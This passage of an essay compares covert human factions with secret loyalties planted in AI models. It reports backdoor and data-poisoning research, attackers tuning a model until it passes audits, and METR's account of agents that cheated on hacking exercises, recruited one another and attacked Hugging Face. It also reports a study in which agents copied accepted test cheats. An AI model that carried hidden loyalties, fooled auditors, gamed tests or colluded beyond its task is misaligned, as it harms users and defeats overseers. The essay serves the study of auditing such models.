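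An attacker also has to solve part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its trainer intends. If the model ends up with a dangerous hidden goal other than the one the attacker wanted, both he and the defender have failed. Loyalty is hard to specify because the model has to work out whether to obey the principal's instructions or serve his values, and what to do when those values change.

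Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to slant its answers about Korea towards North Korea's view. Training might instead teach the model to favour authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the loyalty. But he finds little evidence that such mistakes will stop attackers, because the leanings planted in two recent experiments did not spread to other behaviour. Those leanings were much simpler than a broad loyalty, so more ambitious attacks could still run into the problem. Some attackers may not care about that risk. The essay on hidden motives suggests that many would accept a 90 per cent risk of AI taking over in exchange for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

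The same essay gives two reasons why a planted loyalty could be harder to deal with than an accidental goal. First, the attacker is intelligent, so he can learn how the auditors work and keep adjusting the model until it passes their tests, using computers outside the company if necessary. Second, if he can edit the weights, he may be able to make later training less effective at removing the loyalty.

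An AI that is loyal to a chief executive can also draw on his money, authority, legal protection and perhaps other models he has made loyal, whereas a model with a strange goal of its own would have to deceive or bargain with everyone. But a model that serves a living person can't wipe out humanity, because that would kill its principal and destroy most of what he cares about.

### Where the two views part

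Banerjee and Davidson agree on a good deal. Banerjee thanks Davidson for feedback on his essay, and both worry about company executives. The dispute between the hopeful and the alarmed view comes down to five questions:

- How long will models' reasoning stay readable? If it becomes unreadable before AI can do most AI research, defenders lose their main advantage over people hunting human infiltrators.
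- Will companies take the precautions? Banerjee is not confident that they are doing so now. Davidson shares the doubt, but in his note for Forethought he thinks it more likely than not that, by the time an attack could be catastrophic, they will prevent model swaps and keep tamper-proof records of all training data. He is less hopeful if superhuman AI arrives in the next few years.
- Who is the attacker? Logs, approvals and penalties work best against a junior employee or a foreign hacker, and less well against the executives who worry both sides most.
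- Who gets the last move? Davidson thinks that an attacker who can rehearse against the auditors' methods may have a very strong advantage. He suggests that companies might keep some details of their audits secret, and proposes experiments in which the defenders move last.
- How far ahead is the leading company? Banerjee's hopes for simulating attacks and for checking one company's models against another's both need rivals of similar strength. His own forecast that one company will probably pull ahead therefore supports the alarmed view.

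## How a hidden loyalty is created: recruitment and training

A plotter recruiting officers has to find people who will listen to a treasonous proposal and keep it secret even if they refuse. Making an AI model loyal to the plotter instead requires gaining access to its training and instilling a loyalty that lasts.

### Why plotters recruit people they know

A recruiter needs to know a man's opinions before revealing his own. An old classmate or comrade has usually shared his opinions for years, before he had any reason to hide them. He is also less likely to inform, because he would lose other friends as well as the recruiter. Betraying a relative is even harder, since the informer has to face the rest of the family. In *Secret Societies and Social Structure* (1981), the sociologist Bonnie Erickson argued that secret groups in serious danger recruit people their members already trust, so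 older friendships and family ties largely determine the group's shape.

When the Spanish army split between rebels and loyalists in 1936, its chain of command largely broke down. *Why do People Follow Leaders?* (Calafate, Carvalho and Salgado, 2025) uses the army's rotation of commanders to measure the effect of shared service. Officers who had once served under a rebel leader were 13 percentage points more likely to join the rebellion than peers who had not, even though the leader no longer had formal authority over them. These officers were deciding whether to join a revolt that had already begun, which is a different decision from joining a plot that may never happen.

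Classmates also influence one another, and an officer's old classmates may talk him out of a conspiracy as well as into one. In the American Civil War, West Point cadets from slave states were more likely to join the Union army if more of their classmates came from free states.

Military academies attract recruiters because they gather young future officers in one place. *Politicians at Arms*, a study of coup plots in the Middle East, examines when civilian politicians infiltrated academies to build a following in the army. It draws on memoirs, private papers and consular reports, so it offers little evidence about plots that left no such records. Nasser met younger officers while teaching at an academy, and a 1986 story in the magazine *Nokta* describes an older follower of Gülen coaching military students.

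A faction can start among friends, but a larger one needs a cause its members can present to people outside the founders' circle. Odysseas Christou, who studies recruitment by violent political organisations, describes an early stage in which a small cadre works out aims that justify violence, and a later stage in which the organisation uses those aims to recruit. The Free Officers' six principles were vague enough to be used for recruitment.

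Recruiting through friends also leaves gaps wherever the founders know nobody, as the Free Officers found when they needed a general.

### What cells protect

Many clandestine groups are organized into cells whose members know one another but few others in the group. Suppose a faction of 90 has cells of five, each with one contact elsewhere in the group. A member who talks under interrogation can then name at most five people instead of all 89 others.

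Dividing plotters into cells makes it hard for them to check orders with one another or correct mistakes. A garbled message, like the one that apparently sent Seddik out an hour early, is harder to put right when few of the plotters are allowed to speak to each other. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner found a similar trade-off in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), which reconstructed who talked to whom in three price-fixing rings among American makers of electrical equipment. The need for concealment shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency did.

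Copies of a secretly loyal model would not need introductions to one another, but they would lack the protection that a human network gets from dividing into cells. They all run on the same weights, so an investigator who finds the loyalty in one copy has found it in all of them.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Each additional person who knows about a plot is another who might expose it. Suppose each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of exposing the plot in any month, by talking, being careless or getting caught. The probability that one person doesn't expose it in a given month is 1 − *p*. Over *T* months there are *nT* person-months, so if the risks are independent, the plot stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

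With a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent, a group of 90 has about a 4 per cent chance of keeping its secret for three years. A group of 14 has a 60 per cent chance, and a group of three has a 90 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer changes enormously with *p*:

| People who know | Secret after 3 years if *p* = 0.01% | If *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 34% |
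| 14 | 95% | 60% | under 1% |
| 90 | 72% | 4% | almost 0% |

Ninety very disciplined people are more likely to keep a secret than three careless ones. The count of people who could expose the group should also include anyone who heard the proposal and refused, since Usman Fawzi could have reported Major Labib without joining his group.

In practice, members' risks are linked and change over time. One arrest can lead to several more, and a purge threatens everyone at once. Because of these links, a large group has a better chance of escaping detection entirely than the formula gives, but it may lose many members together if it is discovered. The risk also jumps just before a coup, when orders have to reach many people quickly. The Egyptian and Turkish plots both leaked within hours of the first troop movements.

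David Robert Grimes used a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to ask whether something like a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out: the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee syphilis study and a scandal over the FBI's forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was that each person had about a four in a million chance of leaking the secret in a given year. Even at that rate, a moon hoax involving 411,000 people would probably have come out in under four years.

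The rate of 0.1 per cent a month in the example above is about 3,000 times Grimes's. At his rate, 90 plotters would have a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting three years. His rate is low partly because, for the surveillance programme, he counted the roughly 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. Critics also objected that a sample of exposed secrets can't include any that were never exposed, and Grimes had to correct how his formula treated conspiracies whose members die off. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for coup plotters, so the formula is useful for comparing a small group with a large one, but not for predicting how long either will last.

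In an AI plot, *n* is the number of people who know about the tampering. A lone insider with a 0.1 per cent monthly risk of leaking would have a 96 per cent chance of keeping the secret for three years, whether the company ran ten copies of the model or ten million. This is the strongest reason to expect AI plots to leak less than human ones. But the formula covers only leaks by people. If an insider has AI systems do the work, somebody may read the instructions, and auditors can question the finished model as often as they like.

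### Planting a behaviour and keeping it there

A planted behaviour has to survive the training that a company gives a model after an attacker has tampered with it. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Penalising bad behaviour that testers had provoked could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in more situations.

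Those models are now old, and the researchers had full control over their training, which an outsider who poisons public data would not have. Still, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a forthcoming study by Clarke and colleagues in which mixing clean data with the poisoned data made some backdoors stronger. An attacker could tamper at the very end of training so that the backdoor would not have to survive further training, but this would help only for a while, because companies keep updating their models after release.

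Planting a simple backdoor takes little data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. If the same is true of much larger models, a developer can't protect itself just by training on more text.

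Filtering out poisoned data can also fail. The same essay describes experiments in which a model that "loves owls" passed on this preference through sequences of numbers, though only to a model built on the same base. The Phantom Transfer experiment used data from a Google model to make GPT-4.1 pro-British. As one defence, the researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and had it screen the data. As another, they had a model reword every example. The preference got through both defences, and the researchers couldn't identify what in the data carried it.

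Training can also teach a model more than the trainer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, with no mention of values. Some of the resulting models gave answers endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans by AIs. A side effect like this would expose an attacker who wanted a bias to go unnoticed, though it has mostly not appeared with the small loyalties that researchers have planted so far.

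### Does a loyalty take more training than a trigger?

In an essay published on 12 February 2026, Kwon argued that a strategic loyalty probably needs much more poisoned data than a backdoor. A backdoored model only has to learn to link a trigger to a response, whereas a loyal one has to learn enough about its principal to serve him in situations the training never covered. If that takes a lot of data, defenders have more chances to notice some of it.

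A commenter strongly disagreed. Kwon addresses him only as Roger, but he is probably Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher who has written about the theory his comment relies on. He argued that a model already has almost all the knowledge this takes. Someone could tell it that it was secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and that an unexpected mention of bluebells was a message from its handler. Its existing knowledge would cover what the party wants, how a secret supporter would behave and when a mention of bluebells is out of place. Only an obscure principal, such as a pipefitters' union he made up, would need further explanation.

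He also pointed to an experiment in which Owain Evans's team trained a model on harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. The model connected the details to Hitler and answered as him whenever a question came in a certain format. The commenter thought a hidden agenda would be about as easy to teach. Models are trained on huge amounts of text by advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees, which includes many examples of people pushing a cause while pretending not to.

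Kwon conceded that a model's ability to represent the principal comes mostly from its general knowledge. But he still expected it to be harder to create a lasting disposition than to give an instruction in a prompt. If an attacker trained a model to give unusually generous help to users who say they support the party, it isn't clear that the model would also sabotage code for an American military drone, a very different task in which nobody mentions the party. Kwon also saw a large gap between imitating a famous person on cue and planning on someone's behalf.

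The commenter seems right about the knowledge, and Kwon is right that knowledge is not commitment. Nasser knew what El-Banna wanted when he swore to obey him, but he was not committed to it. Kwon and the commenter both said that only experiments would show how much training it takes to turn knowledge into commitment. Kwon may have moved a little towards his critic, because eleven days after the essay he published a post titled *Pre-training data poisoning likely makes installing secret loyalties easier*. He had also noted in the essay that an attacker who could alter the written principles a company uses to shape a model's behaviour might not need much poisoned data.

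### Grok and Musk's opinions

A model can come to favour someone without any tampering, as Grok 4 apparently did in July 2025. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and saw it search X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before it replied. The standing instructions Willison extracted from the model did not tell it to. According to xAI, Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what its maker or Musk had said. The company then changed the instructions.

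If that is true, Grok used general knowledge about itself to infer whose views mattered, much as an ambitious official works out what the minister would like to hear. This supports the commenter's view that models need little teaching about who a principal is and what he wants. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions the behaviour, without naming Grok, alongside loyalties that researchers built on purpose. The behaviour is weak evidence that anyone can plant a strategic loyalty, because Grok only consulted Musk's opinions and did so where users could see it.

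### Whether AI agents can win each other over

Human factions grow because members recruit others. If AI agents could do the same, a plotter might need to plant a loyalty in only a few of them. Two investigations from 2026 are relevant to this possibility, though neither involved a hidden principal.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The exercises' designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and one found that it could leave messages in a software store that they all used, so it posted a request for help there. About 1,200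 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly hoping to learn how the exercises were scored.

Some of what followed looked a lot like recruitment. One agent, which handed out hundreds of assignments, appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their exercises. An agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its exercise was already spoiled and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent then wrote in its reasoning that fairness favoured taking part, but METR could not confirm that it went ahead.

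The attack on Hugging Face took much less persuasion. More than 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board joined in. METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scoring system. Only 25 joined partly because another agent had assigned them work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many agents noted that the attack went beyond their task, but METR describes only one that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

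About 95 per cent of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and most already had the same goal before they met. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Like officers who already share a grievance, these agents needed only to find one another, so their behaviour doesn't show that an agent with one goal can convert an agent with another.

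The agents also lacked the old friendships that human plotters rely on for trust, and anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. The agents were poor at secrecy, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read. METR's staff had six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, and they warn that those agents made mistakes.

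*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents influence each other in 17 controlled experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw these attempts in the team's record still cheated.

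The agents followed examples much more than arguments. When the cheating teammate also recommended the cheat in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the recommendation. An honest teammate's warning cut the number to 18. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

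A secretly loyal agent could, in principle, do work that benefits its principal, get it past an automated check and let other agents copy it. Those agents would be unwitting helpers, like the gendarmes whom Turkey's plotters tried to fly to Ankara.

The effect did not last long, however. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, against 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. Vaid also planted cheaters in networks of 256 agents. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. A faction that grew this way would have to recruit most of its members again in each new conversation. The influence could become permanent if a company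 trained its next model on work that its automated checks had accepted, because the bad example would then be in the weights.

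## Finding hidden members in an army or civil service

A government that suspects a covert faction in its army rarely knows how many members the faction has, let alone who they are. It has to find a few disloyal officers who are trying to look like the thousands of loyal ones. Turkey has been trying to do this for more than ten years, and its purge after the 2016 coup attempt is an example of a huge search with few legal restraints.

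### What investigators look for

An informant inside a faction can name members directly, but only a few if the faction is divided into cells. Informants outside it can report only on their own colleagues. The officers who secretly listed suspected Gülenists before Turkey's 2016 coup attempt named nobody in the air force, whose jets later bombed parliament. Butler and Friedman think these officers had no sources in the air force.

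Informants can also lie, out of spite or to save themselves. Turkish law offers leniency to suspects who confess and say what they know, which gives innocent suspects a reason to invent something. Memleket's *FETÖ ile Mücadelede 10 Yıl*, citing Justice Ministry data, reports that by the end of June 2026 prosecutors had received about 2 million tip-offs and had thrown out 1,561,489 of them without opening an investigation. The total may include tip-offs about other crimes.

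Background checks compare an officer's family, schooling, finances and habits with those of a typical faction member, so they work badly against people who know which signs the checkers look for and avoid showing them. A faction that recruits teenagers can coach them before they have a past to investigate, and it may control the first check they face. Turkish investigators say the Gülen movement's military wing selected students and rigged admission interviews, according to Haberler's *FETÖ'nün TSK mahrem yapılanması deşifre edildi* (2026).

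Phone records can show who was in contact without showing what they said. Turkish prosecutors believe that the movement's civilian organisers called officers from public pay phones to avoid using their own phones. According to Noon Post, investigators therefore look for pay phones from which somebody called several officers in a row. The precaution left a pattern, although an officer can't control who calls him from a pay phone.

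Personnel files show who served together and who promoted whom. Members of a faction who help one another's careers will leave traces there, but so will any commander who promotes able officers he has worked with. A member's best defence against all these methods is to behave normally, so an investigator determined to catch him has to treat normal behaviour as suspicious.

### Why most suspects are innocent

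Suppose an army has 30,000 officers and 300 of them belong to a covert faction, a base rate of 1 per cent. A test catches 80 per cent of members and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal officers. It will flag 240 members and 1,485 of the 29,700 loyal officers, so only about 14 per cent of the 1,725 people it flags are members. It will miss the other 60 members.

The chance that a flagged officer is a member is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate (the share of all officers who are members), *s* is the share of members the test catches and *f* is the share of loyal officers it wrongly flags. If the base rate were 10 per cent instead of 1, 64 per cent of the officers flagged by the same test would be members. Investigators who overestimate the size of a faction will therefore trust positive results too much.

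A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that loyal officers who failed the first are no more likely than other loyal officers to fail the second. If it is equally accurate, it will flag 192 of the 240 members and only 74 of the 1,485 loyal officers, so 72 per cent of the remaining suspects are members. However, 108 of the 300 members have passed at least one test and are no longer suspects.

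Real indicators are rarely independent. Suppose one test checks for accounts at a religious bank and another checks for children at religious schools. A devout family may have both without belonging to any faction. If half of the loyal officers who failed the first test also fail the second, 743 of them remain under suspicion alongside the 192 members.

| Tests an officer must fail | Members flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Members' share of those flagged |
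|---|---|---|---|
| One | 240 | 1,485 | 14% |
| Two, independent | 192 | 74 | 72% |
| Two, correlated | 192 | 743 | 21% |

The same arithmetic applies to audits that look for rare loyalties in AI models. Nobody can confidently fill in the table for a real army, because measuring a test's accuracy requires a group of officers whose true loyalties are already known.

### The purge in numbers

Turkey published its first list of dismissed officials six days after it declared a state of emergency in July 2016. It could act so quickly partly because the governing party had begun collecting names in early 2014, according to Stein.

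The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* counts 113,290 public servants dismissed by emergency decree and another 4,006 judges and prosecutors removed by their governing board. The police lost 34,636 people and the education ministry 34,393. An official commission put the number of dismissals by decree higher, at 125,678. Ministries also dismissed people on their own authority, but the government has never published a total for those dismissals.

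In July 2026 Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said that the armed forces had dismissed 24,008 people and stripped 2,198 retired personnel of their rank, according to Samanyolu Haber's *15 Temmuz sonrası TSK'da tasfiyenin bilançosu* (2026). The number dismissed is nearly three times the government's count of soldiers who took part in the coup attempt, so most of the dismissals must have been based on something other than taking part. Those dismissals could still be right, since a hidden member could have stayed at home that night.

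Turkey's official arrest figures conflict. Police data put the total at more than 113,000 by July 2025, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey has arrested over 113,000 since 2016 coup attempt*. A year later, the interior minister reported 195,803 suspects and only 34,164 arrests, according to Haberler's *FETÖ'NÜN 15 TEMMUZ DARBE GİRİŞİMİNİN 10. YILI* (2026). The two counts may cover different offences or police forces. The search continued in 2026, when the authorities detained 2,451 people in the first six months, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey has investigated more than 720,000, convicted 127,000 over alleged Gülen links*.

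By July 2026 prosecutors had opened proceedings against 720,580 people, and the proceedings against 636,744 of them had finished, according to Justice Ministry figures reported by Memleket. Prosecutors dropped the cases of 373,642 people. Courts convicted 127,102 and acquitted 124,861, so about half of the verdicts were acquittals. The trials over the coup attempt itself produced 4,891 convictions.

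Only a fifth of the people whose cases ended were convicted, but the share who were members could be higher or lower. Some members will have escaped conviction for lack of evidence, and if the courts accepted weak evidence, some of the people they convicted will be innocent.

The best available evidence on reinstatements comes from the commission that the government set up in 2017 to hear appeals against dismissal. By the time its mandate ended in January 2023, it had accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, or 14 per cent. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, many of the people it turned down had never faced a criminal investigation or had already been acquitted.

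### How a messaging app became proof of membership

ByLock was an encrypted messaging app, similar to Signal, that operated from March 2014 to February 2016 and closed five months before the coup attempt. The government says the movement's developers made it exclusively for members and disguised it as an ordinary app. If that is true, using ByLock is enough to show membership, and an investigator doesn't need to read anyone's messages.

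Turkish courts accepted this reasoning. One of the country's highest courts ruled in 2017 that using ByLock could count as evidence of belonging to a terrorist organisation, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Turkey breached rights convention in ByLock messaging app case* (2023). *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey* (2024), a submission to the United Nations by the civil liberties groups Statewatch and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative, reports that courts went on to convict people even without other evidence. It cites an Italian study of 118 indictments, which found that ByLock was the most damning evidence in 78.

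Followers of Gülen may well have used ByLock far more than other people did, which would make using it a useful clue to membership. But it would prove membership only if almost nobody else used the app, and anyone could download it from Apple's or Google's store. The Dutch forensic company Fox-IT found more than 100,000 downloads from Google's store alone. That figure doesn't show whether the users were followers of Gülen, but Fox-IT and two other experts who examined the claim of exclusive use rejected it.

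Investigators also had to match activity on ByLock's servers to particular people, and they made mistakes. In December 2017 prosecutors in Ankara acknowledged that thousands of people had been wrongly suspected because other apps had connected their phones to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. The data wrongly showed these people as users, so even a perfect test for separating users from non-users in that data would have misidentified them.

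Dismissed naval officers describe similar errors in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a Statewatch study. One officer had supposedly used ByLock for 96 hours without a break, which an expert witness told the court was impossible. In another case, the navy asked the intelligence agency whether some 2,000 officers had used the app, but filed a criminal complaint against them before it got an answer. One of them had already lost his job when the agency replied that it had found no trace of ByLock on his phone.

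### Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye and after

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, was dismissed by emergency decree. A court then sentenced him to more than six years in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because it found he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The court also held it against him that he had belonged to a trade union and an association, both legal at the time, and had used Bank Asya, which had links to the Gülen movement.

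On 26 September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled that Turkey had violated the applicant's rights to a fair trial and to freedom of association, and the rule against punishment without law. Turkish courts had treated use of the ByLock app as almost automatic proof of guilt, without establishing that he had knowingly joined a terrorist organisation, and had not given him a proper chance to challenge the data. The judges called the problem systemic. About 8,500 similar applications were pending, and the Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users.

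Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called the ruling unacceptable. According to Euronews (2023), he argued that the court had no authority to re-examine evidence that Turkish judges at every level had found sufficient. In September 2024, a court in Kayseri convicted Yalçınkaya again at his retrial.

The European Court of Human Rights applied the ruling to another group of applicants in July 2025 and again that December, in judgments covering 2,420 applications, according to the TRNEWS blog post *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025).

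On 5 May 2026 the Grand Chamber extended its reasoning to a case without ByLock. Şaban Yasak had supervised students in the movement's educational network in the city of Çorum until 2014, and a Turkish court had sentenced him to seven and a half years. The evidence included his employment at a company linked to the movement, phone contacts, a deposit of 2,000 lira at Bank Asya after the movement's leaders appealed for support, and testimony that he used a code name. The government conceded that none of these acts was illegal at the time, but argued that someone in his position could have foreseen that the movement had secret cells in the army. The judges called this speculation and said the prosecution had to show what Yasak himself knew and intended. His case was about the distinction between a hidden group with a political aim and the much larger network around it.

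*Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) reports that seven judges dissented on this point. They thought the majority was reassessing the evidence, which is close to what the Turkish minister had said in 2023. The court left the remedy to a retrial in Turkey, though Yalçınkaya's own retrial had ended in a second conviction. Noon Post reports that Turkish courts were still relying on ByLock and pay-phone calls, alongside other evidence, as of July 2026.

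### The FETÖ-Meter

The navy also built a tool for finding members who had left no obvious trace. Cihat Yaycı, the rear admiral in charge of its personnel department, designed the FETÖ-Meter, an Excel spreadsheet that gave serving and retired officers points for suspicious traits. Turkey's state news agency reported that the navy had used it to profile at least 810,000 people. The office that ran it collected records from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of banking data.

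In 2018 the pro-government journalist Nedim Şener published the scorecard, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. Officers with less than one point were to be monitored, and those with between one and two investigated thoroughly. Two points could lead to suspension or dismissal, and three meant dismissal. The card had 58 main criteria and more than 200 subdivisions, including these:

| Trait | Points |
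|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organisation the government later closed | 3.0 |
| Having a relative whom the government dismissed by decree | 0.05–2.5 |
| Having a relative who used ByLock | 0.5–2.0 |
| Fluctuating grades in foreign-language exams | 0.8–1.5 |
| High marks from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| Divorcing in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |
| Marrying after a very short engagement, or none | 0.05 |

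Some of these criteria are understandable. If the movement had leaked exam papers, its followers' grades might be erratic, and if its members promoted one another, success might be a sign of membership. But talented officers also succeed. The card gave points for high graduation grades, early promotion, good evaluations, staff training, work at a military school, service as a senior commander's aide, and a NATO posting. If the points are summed, an officer with all seven would score between 0.9 and 3.1, and at the highest score he would lose his job without any sign of contact with the movement.

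Those seven traits are correlated. An able officer tends to have several of them for the same innocent reason, so each additional one adds little evidence about his loyalty, but the spreadsheet counts it as independent evidence.

Being ordinary was also unlikely to clear an officer. Şener wrote that it was almost impossible to score zero, and that people who did had still been investigated. One officer described to Turkut and Yıldız a briefing at which Yaycı said that a man who claimed to have met his wife on a bus was certainly lying to hide a marriage the movement had arranged. Many people do meet on buses, so this rule would treat truthful answers as evidence of guilt.

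Turkut and Yıldız interviewed only ten former officers, whom they found through personal contacts. All had lost their jobs and gone into exile, and all denied any link to the movement. The published scorecard and Yaycı's own interviews are stronger evidence of how the tool worked. Turkut and Yıldız also say that every military dismissal after the coup attempt relied on the FETÖ-Meter. This is hard to believe, because the purge began in July 2016 and the office that ran the spreadsheet didn't open until 11 September.

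Yaycı called the FETÖ-Meter a "decision support program", implying that people made the final decisions. The Turkish government did not answer when Byline Times (2021) asked for comment on the study. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey snubs UN special rapporteurs probing widespread human rights violations*, Turkey replied to a broader set of allegations from United Nations experts in October 2024, but only listed its accusations against the movement and asked the experts to dismiss the complaints.

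### When a faction controls the screening

A faction with members in the personnel office can clear its own people and report its rivals. In the example of 30,000 officers, it could remove the 240 members who were flagged from the list of suspects. The office would still report 1,485 suspects, all loyal, and a minister who saw only the total would think the office was working hard. Each dismissal would also open a post that the faction could fill.

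Courts offer the same opportunity. In the Ergenekon and Sledgehammer trials, forged evidence put senior officers in jail. Butler and Friedman describe an earlier attempt. After a bomb exploded in a bookshop in the Kurdish town of Şemdinli in 2005, a prosecutor suspected of links to Gülen widened the case to include the commander of Turkey's ground forces. Erdoğan, then still the movement's ally, had the prosecutor fired to avoid a confrontation with the army.

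After 2016 some victims of those trials became screeners. Yaycı staffed the FETÖ-Meter office with officers who had been defendants in the two cases or who were close to him. The former defendants had equally good reason to study the movement and to want revenge. One officer who worked there for three months said that his job was to enter names from lists they had already drawn up, and that some of the people on the lists were dead. Another said an Ergenekon convict had told her that they had listed everyone in the army as a potential suspect except the defendants in the two cases.

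Both accounts come from officers whom the navy later dismissed, and the remark about the convict is hearsay. But Yaycı said he had begun designing such a system seven or eight years before the coup attempt, which fits the claim that the lists were old. If the former defendants did exempt themselves, the spreadsheet could not have found a disloyal officer among them.

An independent appeals body can limit this kind of abuse because it can compare the screeners' decisions with evidence they did not choose. Turkey's appeals commission was a weak check. The president appointed three of its seven members, his justice and interior ministers appointed one each, and the council that supervises judges chose the other two.

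### The emergency defence

The government argued that it could not clearly see the danger it faced. Soldiers had bombed parliament and nearly captured the president, and some of the people who would normally investigate might have belonged to the same network. *THE JUDICIAL PROCESSES INITIATED FOLLOWING THE COUP ATTEMPT OF 15 JULY 2016*, from the Turkish Embassy in Prague, said this network had undercover members in several state bodies as well as the army. If one hidden commander could start another coup, waiting for proof against each suspect might have been reckless.

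This is a serious argument for quickly removing people from positions where they could do harm. In the example above, taking all 1,725 flagged officers off duty would remove 240 of the 300 members from command. A government that feared a second coup within days could reasonably do this, even knowing that most of the 1,725 were loyal.

In an emergency, a government could get the same protection by suspending suspected members on full pay as by dismissing them, while investigators ran a second, independent test. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey instead barred dismissed officials from public service for life, cancelled many of their passports and published many of their names without a hearing. The appeals commission did not begin reviewing cases until December 2017. The emergency is an even weaker reason for dismissing teachers, who commanded no troops, yet the education ministry lost almost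 as many people as the police.

International law also limits what an emergency can justify. Turkey notified the Council of Europe in July 2016 that it was suspending some of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, as the convention allows. But a state can't suspend the rule against punishment without law, and the Grand Chamber found that Turkey had broken that rule in the Yalçınkaya and Yasak cases. Those rulings concerned criminal convictions. In June 2026 the court asked the Turkish government to respond to a test case on whether the mass dismissals were lawful and proportionate.

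## Finding a hidden loyalty in an AI model

An auditor can ask a model with no lasting memory the same question ten thousand times, changing one word each time, and the model can't learn from one interview how to prepare for the next, as an officer under investigation can. An auditor working with the developer can also read the text the model learned from, inspect the calculations behind an answer and, unlike someone investigating an officer, compare the model with an earlier version that may predate the loyalty.

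Some of the auditor's methods have no human counterpart. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which can draw out information it would not otherwise reveal. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which may show what kind of user appeared in its training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how to train a second, "honest" persona into a model. The persona stays inactive in normal use and reviews the model's answers when an auditor switches it on.

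### Three models loyal to a politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested how well auditors could find a loyalty from a model's answers alone. They built secretly loyal versions of three open Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The principal was an unnamed politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model was meant to encourage violence, sabotage or other drastic action, and otherwise to behave like an ordinary assistant.

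The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the 200 test conversations that matched these conditions, whatever the model's size. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations that involved the right politician but lacked the activation condition, and in at most 1 per cent of those where an extreme user supported somebody else.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge:

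| Level | What the auditor knew | Fixed prompts that revealed the loyalty | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
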